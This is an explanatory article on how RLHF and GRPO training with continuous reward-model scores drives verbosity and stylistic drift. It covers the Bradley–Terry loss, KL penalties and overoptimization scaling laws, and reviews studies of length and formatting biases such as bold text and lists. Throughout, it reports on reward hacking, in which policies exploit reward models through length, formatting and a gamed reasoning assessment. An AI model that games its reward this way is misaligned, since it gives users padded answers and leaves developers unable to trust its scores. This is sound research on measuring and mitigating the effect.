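# Verbosity and stylistic drift driven by continuous reward-model scores

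## Why a graded score keeps pushing after an answer is good enough

In research on chat models, verbosity means length that adds nothing to an answer. Stylistic drift is the wider tendency of a model to develop stylistic habits nobody asked for as training goes on, such as more headings and bullet points, more confident wording, and more praise of the user. Both occur even in answers that are correct and complete. One explanation is that in the last part of training, developers adjust the model to raise a numerical score that stands in for human approval. A change of style can often raise the score slightly even when the answer is already correct, and training keeps changing the style as long as this is possible.

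### How preferences become a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score each one with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring answers more probable. In some pipelines, the preferences come from another language model instead of people.

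Developers want some change of style from RLHF. Lambert contrasts how two large models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no such training, supplies the name and then continues with fragments of web text about executive orders and calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through RLHF and related training, names the president in one sentence and gives his dates in another. Lambert says this training mostly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify. The question is how far the style changes and what stops it from changing further.

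The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. From many such pairs the reward model has to learn a single number r(x, y) for any prompt x and answer y. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, describe the usual construction, in which developers take a fine-tuned language model and add a final layer that outputs one number. They train it under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that the chosen answer y_w beats the rejected answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training minimizes the average, over all pairs, of

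−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 1 in the right direction corresponds to a 73% chance and a loss of 0.31, and a gap of 3 to a 95% chance and a loss of 0.05. The loss shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero.

This formula has no threshold for a good enough answer. When both answers in a pair are correct, one is still labeled better, and whatever decided the choice affects the score, whether it was a useful extra detail or just the answer's appearance. The loss also depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference data therefore determine the scores only up to a shift for each prompt. A 7 on one question may not mean the same as a 7 on another, so the scale has no natural pass mark at which a developer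 could stop training.

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, written π. In its usual form the last step of RLHF maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference model π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from which the policy starts. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree, and its unit here is the nat. The constant β is the price of each nat. The problem has an exact solution:

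π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Small gaps in score can matter a good deal. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.15, the higher-scoring one would win a comparison 54% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. But with β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces it about four and a half times as often as the other.

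The size of the scores matters as well as their order. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, and that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still lead to different policies. A benchmark that checks only whether a reward model picks the right answer in each pair cannot detect that difference.

### Pass/fail and graded rewards in GRPO

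A reward need not be graded. For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer and return 1 or 0. The contrast between the two kinds of reward shows most plainly in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. It gives each answer an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

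Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four answers to the same question are all correct and complete, and differ only in length and layout.

| Answer | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Graded score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 7.10 | −1.07 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 7.15 | −0.53 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 7.20 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 7.35 | +1.60 |

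The pass/fail rewards all equal their mean, so every advantage is zero and this group has no effect on training. The graded scores have a mean of 7.20 and a standard deviation of 0.094, and dividing by such a small number turns gaps of a few hundredths into values around one. Training now makes D more likely and A less likely, even though A is just as correct. Scores of 4, 5, 6 and 9 would have produced the same four advantages, so after the division, tiny gaps can give the same training signal as large ones.

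The exact figures, but not the pattern, depend on how the standard deviation is estimated. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, uses the group size in the denominator, as here. Dividing by one less than the group size gives −0.93, −0.46, 0 and +1.39. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a different loss for the same family of algorithms, notes that the estimate also varies with the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards.

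When every sampled answer to a prompt is correct, all the answers get zero advantage and the prompt contributes nothing to training, which is a nuisance for people who train models on mathematics. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, reports that the number of such prompts keeps growing during training, leaving fewer useful prompts in each batch. The system therefore samples extra prompts and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and that accuracy levelled off at the same time. Right-or-wrong scoring also gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a rigorous derivation, which is a fair argument for grading. But *PAPO* also found that when the reward came only from a graded assessment of the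 reasoning, the model learned to exploit the assessment, a failure known as reward hacking.

The magnified gaps can do harm when they consist mostly of noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as the answer's true quality plus noise. If the answers to a prompt differ a lot in quality, dividing by the standard deviation is harmless or even useful. If they are about equally good, most of the spread is noise, and the division makes that noise as large as a real difference in quality. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with eight answers per prompt and a Bradley–Terry reward model, leaving out the division raised the length-corrected win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. On a set of creative-writing prompts, the win rate rose from 61.1%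 to 68.1%. With pass/fail rewards in mathematics, the division made little difference. These results support the account of amplification, but because they measure quality, they don't show that the division amplified length in particular.

The same effect is visible in image generators. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar pictures, and that the size of the training update was inversely proportional to the standard deviation of those scores. The paper calls the result an "illusory advantage". Scores kept rising while the pictures got worse. Training on one reward model led to oversaturated colours and training on another to unnatural darkness, so the direction of the drift depended on the reward model. The paper adds that shrinking the advantages only slows the drift, because its direction stays the same. This also applies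 to text. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the four answers above would have advantages of −0.10, −0.05, 0 and +0.15, which are smaller but in the same order.

A pass/fail reward doesn't guarantee short answers either. The usual GRPO loss divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one. *OR Else* credits Dr. GRPO, an earlier variant of the algorithm, with finding a bias of this kind toward longer responses, and Li and colleagues changed the averaging in their own loss for the same reason. Longer answers may also be correct more often, in which case a checker favours them legitimately. But the pass/fail reward does remove any preference among answers that already pass. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies every correct answer's probability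 by the same factor, exp(1/β), so the mix of styles among correct answers stays as it was in the reference model.

### Where the push stops

The KL penalty keeps length from growing without limit, even when the graded score never levels off. A simple case shows how. Suppose the reference model's answers to a prompt have normally distributed lengths, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation σ of 50. Suppose also that, all else equal, the score rises by k = 0.002 for every extra token, and that the KL penalty's coefficient β is 0.1. The straight line is an idealization, and its slope is modest, since by the Bradley–Terry formula an answer fifty tokens longer would win a comparison 52.5% of the time.

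The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each length L by exp(kL/β). Multiplying a normal curve by this exponential gives another normal curve of the same width, with its mean shifted by kσ²/β. Here the shift is 0.002 × 2,500 / 0.1 = 50 tokens, which raises the mean length to 250. The divergence between two normal curves of equal width is the square of the shift divided by 2σ², or 2,500 / 5,000 = 0.5 nats.

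At that point, one more token of average length adds 0.002 to the expected score and the same amount to the penalty, which grows by β times the move divided by σ², or 0.1 × 50 / 2,500. The gain in score is larger than the added penalty below 250 tokens and smaller above it. Halving β to 0.05 raises the balance point to 300 tokens, which doubles the move and quadruples the divergence to 2.0 nats.

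The push therefore stops at a length that doesn't depend on how much text the reader needs. The optimum would be 250 tokens whether the question needed 180 or 400. The shift in mean length depends on the slope of the score, the penalty weight β, and the square of the standard deviation of the reference model's answer lengths. With the same slope and β, doubling that standard deviation from 50 to 100 tokens quadruples the shift, to 200 tokens, so the drift should be largest on open-ended questions, where a model's answers vary most in length.

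If the score stopped rising at 220 tokens, the mean length would be about 223 at β = 0.1 and no more than about 253 however small β became. If the score kept rising linearly, the mean would be 200 + 5/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks, so only the penalty would limit length.

The penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, useful or not, so raising β to limit length also limits the improvements that developers use RLHF to get. Chen and colleagues found that a larger β prevented excessive growth in length, but the policy stayed closer to its starting point and did worse in comparisons judged by another model.

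### Overoptimization and its curves

Length is a small example of a much broader claim, that optimizing an imperfect goal drives a system to extremes where the goal no longer matches what its designers wanted. This is often summarized as Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in language models. Early in training, higher scores go with better answers. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial marks of quality. The survey presents this as a structural consequence of reducing many human values to one number. The length example supports a weaker version of the claim, in which how far the policy moves toward the extreme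 depends on how easy it is to move.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quantified the claim in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 synthetic pairs with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score. They used both PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

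The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants and b has nothing to do with the penalty β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance all the improvement has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula from runs with n up to 1,000 and then tested it on a run with n up to 60,000, so the extension was a true prediction. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, which means a later and higher peak. More preference data helped as well, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

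They also found that, at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner on the same path, as early stopping would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Gao and colleagues also use answer length to explain the decline in true reward. If a proxy were the true reward plus well-behaved random noise, optimizing it would improve the true reward by less than the proxy score indicated, but would never lower it. The true reward can fall if longer answers were better throughout the training data and the reward model learned to score length itself. Past some point, extra length stops helping, but the score keeps rising. They expect this sort of failure to account for most of the decline in their curves, and they mention in a footnote that they had seen optimized policies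 write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. Length may also correlate with quality without causing it. If informative answers happen to be long, selecting for length makes answers longer without making them more informative.

The gold model is a weak point for studying verbosity in particular, because its score counts as the truth by definition. If the people whose preferences shaped it preferred long answers, the gold score would count length as quality, and length could drift while the gold score was still rising. The paper lists this gap between labels and what people actually want as its main limitation.

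*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same shape in methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. A quadratic in d, the shape that Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the data do not settle which formula is right. Adding a correction for length to the training objective changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not relieve the overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held to a tighter KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length. A tight budget may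 therefore limit how far a model moves while length accounts for more of the movement.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. While K is below log M, increasing it raises the achievable gain. Once K passes log M, the comparisons contain no more information to justify further movement, and a larger budget only adds room for overoptimization. More data raises this ceiling slowly, with an increase from 600 comparisons to 360,000 (600 squared) raising it by a factor of √2.

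They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M reached 99.0%, so the square root is hardly established for that model, though it did fit better for the larger proxies. The experiment selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. In all three of these studies, a model judged answer quality. The rise and fall are now well supported, but the amount of training after which human readers would see a chat model get worse is still mostly a guess.

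## Length: the 2023 study of three RLHF tasks

Answers were already getting longer in the first large RLHF experiments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO and a reward model learned from human comparisons. They suspected that length would distort those comparisons, so they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long. The trained models' summaries were still longer than the human-written ones.

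To see how much this mattered, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted which of two summaries a labeler would prefer from who wrote each one and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gave a prediction for summaries of equal length. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which labelers preferred the models' summaries to the human ones by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the largest model. It also removed about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

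Summaries grew longer whether the preferences used in training came from people or from a language model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), they averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 161 after reinforcement learning with human preferences, and 164 after reinforcement learning with AI preferences.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) criticize RLHF research for largely dismissing increases in output length. This is slightly unfair to Stiennon and colleagues, who reported the increase, corrected for it, and explained it by the labelers' preference for longer summaries within the limit. But correcting a win rate afterwards doesn't show what the reward model has learned to score or how much of the rise in score during training comes from length, both of which Singhal and colleagues tried to measure.

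### Three tasks and one algorithm

They used three sets of preference pairs, all about helpfulness but with labels from different sources. The WebGPT set comes from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), for which contractors compared paragraph-length answers from a model that searched the web. Stack consists of pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, which is synthetic, a language model wrote both replies to each conversation, and its prompt for the rejected reply contained an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

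The rest of the procedure was standard. Singhal and colleagues started from versions of the language model LLaMA-7B that had already learned to follow instructions. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on each set of pairs and ran PPO against it for 150 to 200 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.04. They then sampled answers to 500 new prompts per task and found that the answers had become longer on all three tasks.

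| Dataset | Source of the labels | Preference pairs | Mean tokens before PPO | Mean tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Paid contractors | 19,600 | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | Upvotes | 100,000 | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | Instructions to a model | 40,000 | 59 | 94 |

These averages probably understate the growth on Stack. Singhal and colleagues cut off every sampled answer at 256 tokens, so the average after training is at that limit, and some of the Stack examples they print stop mid-sentence. On WebGPT, the limit during training was 156 tokens, but the trained model averaged 230 when allowed to write more, so it had apparently learned to keep writing in general.

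### How much of the gain was length

Length and score could still have risen for separate reasons. To check, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average score in each bucket before and after PPO. Scores within the buckets would rise if training had taught the model to write better-scoring answers of the same length. They would stay the same if it had only taught the model to write more, because answers would just move from short buckets to long ones. The non-length reward gain is the average rise within the buckets, weighted by the number of answers in each.

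For example, suppose that before training, 80% of a model's answers fall in a short bucket with a mean score of 0, and 20% in a long bucket with a mean score of 1. Training swaps the proportions and raises the mean score in each bucket by 0.1, so the overall mean rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7 gain comes from higher scores at the same length, so the non-length share is 14%.

In the experiment, the non-length share of the gain in score was 2.0% on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. The total gain was similar on the three tasks, between 0.82 and 0.94 points, but on WebGPT only 0.02 points of it appeared within the length buckets. Making an answer 40 tokens longer often raised its score more than PPO did at a fixed length. The Stack figure needs some caution because answers there had little room to grow before they reached the length cap. Singhal and colleagues give this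 as one reason for the higher share, and add that technical questions may require the model to learn something besides length.

The measure can also overstate the role of length. Adding an example or a missing step makes an answer longer and may make it better, but under the bucketing the whole improvement counts as length. A share of 2.0% therefore means that almost all of the gain came with extra words, whatever those words contained.

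Singhal and colleagues next tried to hold length down during PPO. In one run they tripled the KL coefficient to 0.12, in another they rescaled the scores by their running mean and standard deviation, and in a third they excluded answers more than 24 tokens longer than the starting average from training. A fourth method, penalizing length directly, kept the reward from rising on two of the tasks. In every run that trained successfully, answers still ended up longer than before PPO, and the reward was lower than with the standard procedure.

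On WebGPT, rescaling the scores cut the mean length from 230 tokens to 128, and leaving out long answers cut it to 127. Language-model judges preferred these shorter answers to the standard ones 49% and 48% of the time, respectively, so removing about a hundred tokens per answer made almost no difference to their preferences. Some of the longer answers had probably reached the 256-token cap, and the judges may have marked them down for stopping abruptly. On Stack and RLCD, the same judges clearly preferred the standard model to the length-restrained ones.

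In the idealized calculation with normally distributed lengths, tripling the KL coefficient cuts the growth in length to a third. In the study's runs with a higher coefficient, the growth fell from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT and from 54 to 47 on Stack, but rose from 35 to 38 on RLCD. The calculation describes the best possible policy for a given penalty, which a run of 200 steps with capped answers may not reach. Developers can't count on the KL penalty to control length predictably.

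### A reward for length alone

The boldest experiment in the study dispensed with the learned reward model. Singhal and colleagues ran PPO with the reward

1 − |len/L − 1|,

where len is the length of the answer and L is a target length. The content of the answer doesn't enter into it. If L were 200, an answer of 100 tokens would get 0.5, one of 200 tokens would get the maximum of 1, and one of 300 tokens would get 0.5 again. Only the KL penalty kept the model writing sensible text.

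They then compared each trained model with its starting point using AlpacaFarm, in which a panel of 12 simulated annotators built from OpenAI's models picks the better of two answers. The model trained for length alone won 56% of the comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The model trained with the learned reward model won 58%, 58% and 63%. Sampling eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest won 57% on Stack without any training.

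With 500 prompts, each of these win rates has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the data can't establish whether the length-only reward was better or worse than the learned one on any task. Still, a reward that measures only length can produce about the same measured improvement as one trained on up to 100,000 preference pairs. Either the learned reward models contributed little beyond length, or the judges didn't notice what else they contributed.

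The length-only reward peaks at a target length L. Each extra token adds 1/L to the reward up to the target and subtracts 1/L beyond it. The reward model it replaced has no such peak, and in these experiments its score kept rising with length as far as the models could write. The success of the length-only run is therefore evidence that the judges preferred longer outputs up to the chosen length, but it doesn't show whether they would have preferred even longer ones.

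### What the reward model had learned

PPO optimizes only the reward model's score, so a preference for length has to come from that model or the data behind it. One of the smaller experiments by Singhal and colleagues supports this. They trained another reward model on preferences about harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest reply. Its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO against it did not make answers longer.

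For the three helpfulness tasks, they measured the correlation within sets of eight answers to the same prompt. They also calculated how often a rule of always choosing the longer answer would agree with the label.

| Dataset | Accuracy of choosing the longer answer | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 62% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
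| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The labels favor longer answers only slightly, and least of all on WebGPT, where the correlation between length and score is highest. Both can be true because a correlation measures how consistently the score follows length and is a poor measure of how steeply the score rises. A reward model for WebGPT that had learned only to recognize the longer answer would minimize the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring that answer higher by log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23. That gap is small, but nothing except length would affect the scores. A slight imbalance in the labels can therefore produce a very high correlation if the reward model can learn little else.

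The training records suggest that something like this happened. Singhal and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes over its data and, after every pass but the first, recorded the gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers. The average gap for a pair measures the model's confidence in the label. For most pairs it was near zero, so the model never learned which answer was better. A minority of "easy" pairs had large positive gaps, and in most of these the preferred answer was the longer one. Where the model was confidently wrong, the preferred answer was usually the shorter one, so the model was relying on length in both cases.

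This is better evidence of what the reward model relied on than of why. A model that depends on length will be confident about the pairs that length decides, so the easy pairs could be a result of the bias as well as its source. Removing them is a fairer test, and it didn't help much. Singhal and colleagues trained new reward models on roughly the least confident half of the pairs. After PPO, answers on RLCD averaged 97 tokens, as long as before. Answers on WebGPT shrank to 141 tokens, but judges preferred them to the standard model's answers only 44% of the time.

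Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data by discarding pairs until, for each difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. This worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and judges preferred them to the standard model's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the score still correlated strongly with length after balancing, answers averaged 82 tokens, and judges preferred them only 44% of the time. The study has no comparable PPO result for WebGPT. Balancing also made the reward models less accurate, as one would expect if it removes a cue that helped them predict labels.

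Even the result on Stack is not entirely clear, because the standard model's answers were running into the length cap. The judges were therefore often comparing a complete answer of about 150 tokens with a longer one that was cut off, and some of the 57% may reflect a preference for complete answers.

Singhal and colleagues also added training pairs meant to teach the reward models something better than length. They paired the rejected answer to a prompt with a preferred answer to a different prompt and labeled the rejected one as better because it at least addressed the question. A reward model cannot rank such pairs correctly by length alone. With 25% more data of this kind, WebGPT answers fell to 139 tokens and did about as well as the standard ones, with judges preferring them 49% of the time. On Stack, length hardly changed, at 256 tokens, but judges preferred the new answers 58% of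 the time. On RLCD, answers grew to 112 tokens and judges preferred them 44% of the time. Neither this fix nor the earlier one worked on all three tasks.

Part of the difficulty may be that the label doesn't record why a contractor preferred an answer. Nakano and colleagues asked their contractors to weigh several things for each WebGPT comparison, beginning with unsupported claims and whether the answer dealt with the core question. Additional helpful information counted in an answer's favor, and irrelevant information counted against it, usually with the lowest priority. The contractors rated several of these separately, but the reward model in *WebGPT* learned only from the final verdict. If a contractor chose a longer answer because it contained a useful extra fact, the label recorded only the choice.

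Better instructions may help labelers set length aside. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labelers compared summaries of different lengths by judging which made better use of a budget equal to its own length. The paper reports that length had no significant effect on judged quality. The study had no second group of labelers with ordinary instructions, so the comparison with earlier work is indirect, but it suggests that people can disregard length when asked.

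### Whether the extra length was worth having

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that people may legitimately prefer longer, more informative text. Their examples show how hard it is to separate length from informativeness. Before PPO, the WebGPT model answered a multiple-choice question about what a magnet can separate with "paper cups and plastic cups", which is wrong. After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminum nails and discussed each of the other options, but it also falsely claimed that a magnetic force between the two metals would pull them apart. When someone asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the trained model kept the original one-sentence answer and added discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, then a closing summary that said little new.

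Stiennon and colleagues had better evidence that length can be useful, because people rated the summaries. When they tested their models on news articles, labelers rated the first three sentences of an article above the reference summaries in the dataset, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The three sentences were about 50% longer. Correcting for length reduced their rating to 5.68, so length accounted for about four-fifths of the advantage. But the longer summaries also covered more of the article, which makes a summary more useful.

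Extra length also seemed to matter less as summaries got longer. For the largest model trained with human feedback, whose summaries averaged 175 characters on these articles, each additional 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher. For the four kinds of summary that averaged 300 characters or more, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.37 points. One model with no training in summarization was an exception, with 142-character summaries but an increase of only 0.30 points. If people's preference for length does weaken, a reward score that keeps rising with length will overvalue long summaries.

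*A Long Way to Go* used language models as judges. Such models favor long answers, which is why later versions of these tests report length-corrected win rates. This bias weakens the length-only experiment as evidence about quality, because the judges would rate a model trained to write long answers highly whether or not a reader would. It affects the findings about the reward model less, because the correlation between score and length and the non-length reward gain are calculated from the reward scores, without a judge.

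In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues say the study shows that models learn to pad their text with repetition and empty phrases. That claim goes beyond what the study measured, which was length, score and simulated preference. The study did not count how many of the added sentences were redundant. It also did not have readers compare the long answers with edited versions that kept every useful point, which would help show whether the extra length was verbosity.

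### Other models and methods

Singhal and colleagues used models that are small by current standards and trained them with low-rank adapters, which adjust a small number of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged. Smaller models tend to depend more on length, so the 2023 percentages may not apply to much larger systems. The researchers tested a reward model with 13 billion parameters and found it only slightly more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter version, but they did not report whether its scores correlated less with length.

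Related experiments support the basic finding. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They used it to score 4,000 answers from a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning and found a strong correlation between length and score. To correct for this, they trained two reward models together. The smaller one, with 560 million parameters, received inputs with random noise added. The noise obscured the meaning of the words but not their number, so this model tended to learn length. The larger one, with seven billion parameters, could then learn what remained. PPO used only the larger model, whose scores were spread more evenly across lengths.

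Outputs also got longer without a separate reward model. When Singhal and colleagues used DPO to train on the same preference pairs from the three datasets, mean length rose from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were smaller than with PPO. DPO was somewhat less accurate than the explicit reward models at predicting which answer people had preferred.

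Wang and colleagues describe a similar bias in process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of the final answer. These models gave higher scores to longer steps even when the logic was unchanged. Such results extend the 2023 study to new settings more than they repeat it. The direction of the bias can also vary with the data, as the harmlessness experiment suggested, and some newer reward models favor shorter answers.

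## Lists, emojis, jargon and vagueness: tests of what preference models reward

Researchers studied length first, partly because it is easy to count. Other surface features are harder to isolate, because an answer with headings and bullet points is usually longer too, and may be better organized. Two studies tried to separate the effects of these features on preference models, a term that covers reward models and LLM judges (language models prompted to pick the better of two answers).

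### Formatting in labels and in matched pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". They first counted how often each pattern occurred in preferred and rejected answers. Their data included 55,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, and GPT-4's judgments of answers from 258 models for AlpacaEval. Both people and GPT-4 favored longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, though GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. Only GPT-4 favored emojis and links.

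The patterns mattered less in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rates helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and their average determines the label. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rating these qualities separately reduces the influence of formatting on the result.

Counts like these can't show whether formatting caused the preference, since a model that writes lists may also give more accurate answers. The researchers therefore gave preference models pairs of answers that differed in only one pattern. The table shows how often each model chose the answer with the pattern. In the remaining cases it chose the plain answer or rated the two equally.

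| Preference model | Type | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 80% | 44.5% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| FsfairX | Bradley–Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | Reward model with several scores | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| Pairwise-model | Reads both answers together | 95.5% | 91% | 48.5% | 80.5% |
| Zephyr-Beta | DPO model | 37.5% | 82% | 26.5% | 58% |

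Four of these five models favored bold text, but the models differed on emojis and links. GPT-4 Turbo almost never chose a plain answer. In the list comparisons, it preferred the plain version in only 2.5% of pairs and called 53% a tie, so its 44.5% for lists does not show neutrality.

These percentages are a poor measure of how strong a preference is, as are the correlations between score and length in the 2023 study. A reward model that added only 0.01 for bold text would score the bold version higher in every matched pair, though GRPO can magnify even a bonus that small.

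In one of the paper's examples, two answers correctly calculate that a 60-meter building casts a shadow of about 148.5 meters when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 first preferred the answer with more formal notation, but switched to the other after the researchers put parts of it in bold.

Different reward models may favor bold text because they represent it in similar ways. *SteerRM* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, and found formatting features in the early layers that carried over from one reward model to another. One of these features responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text, both around the names of company staff and around the selling points of a house.

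### From a few biased pairs to a biased policy

Zhang and colleagues next tested how much biased data it takes to give a reward model this preference. They filtered formatted answers out of UltraFeedback, then added pairs that ranked the formatted version of an answer above the plain one. Less than 1% biased data was enough to produce a strong bias.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reused this procedure, with bold text in 0.7% of the training pairs and lists in 1.4%. It reports that an uncorrected reward model chose the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. Zhang and colleagues give identical figures for their uncorrected model, so these results may not be an independent replication.

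The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain why so few pairs are enough. The two answers in an added pair have the same content, so the reward model can lower its loss on that pair only by scoring their formatting differently. All the added pairs shift the scores in the same direction, and the filtered data contain almost no pairs that would shift them back. In a dataset of 60,000 pairs, 0.7% would be 420 pairs.

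Deleting every pair with a formatted answer removed the preference, bringing the win rates to 49.0% for bold text and 52.5% for lists. But it discarded 57% of the original pairs, and accuracy on the "Chat Hard" part of RewardBench, a test set for reward models, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. An adaptation of the method in *ODIN* cut the bias with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

The researchers then used the biased reward models to choose answers from Llama-3-8B-it by best-of-n sampling. With a reward model trained on both kinds of biased pairs, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained only on filtered data, so filtering had not made it neutral.

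Training a policy had a larger effect. Offline DPO used only answers from the starting model. Iterative DPO split the same 60,000 prompts into three rounds and sampled new answers from the latest model in each round.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
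| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Sampling new answers each round can make a habit reinforce itself. When 0.4% of answers contain bold text, two independent answers to the same prompt differ in it less than 1% of the time, so the reward model rarely compares a bold answer with a plain one. At 26.9%, they differ 39% of the time. As the habit becomes more common, each new round therefore has more pairs that can reinforce it.

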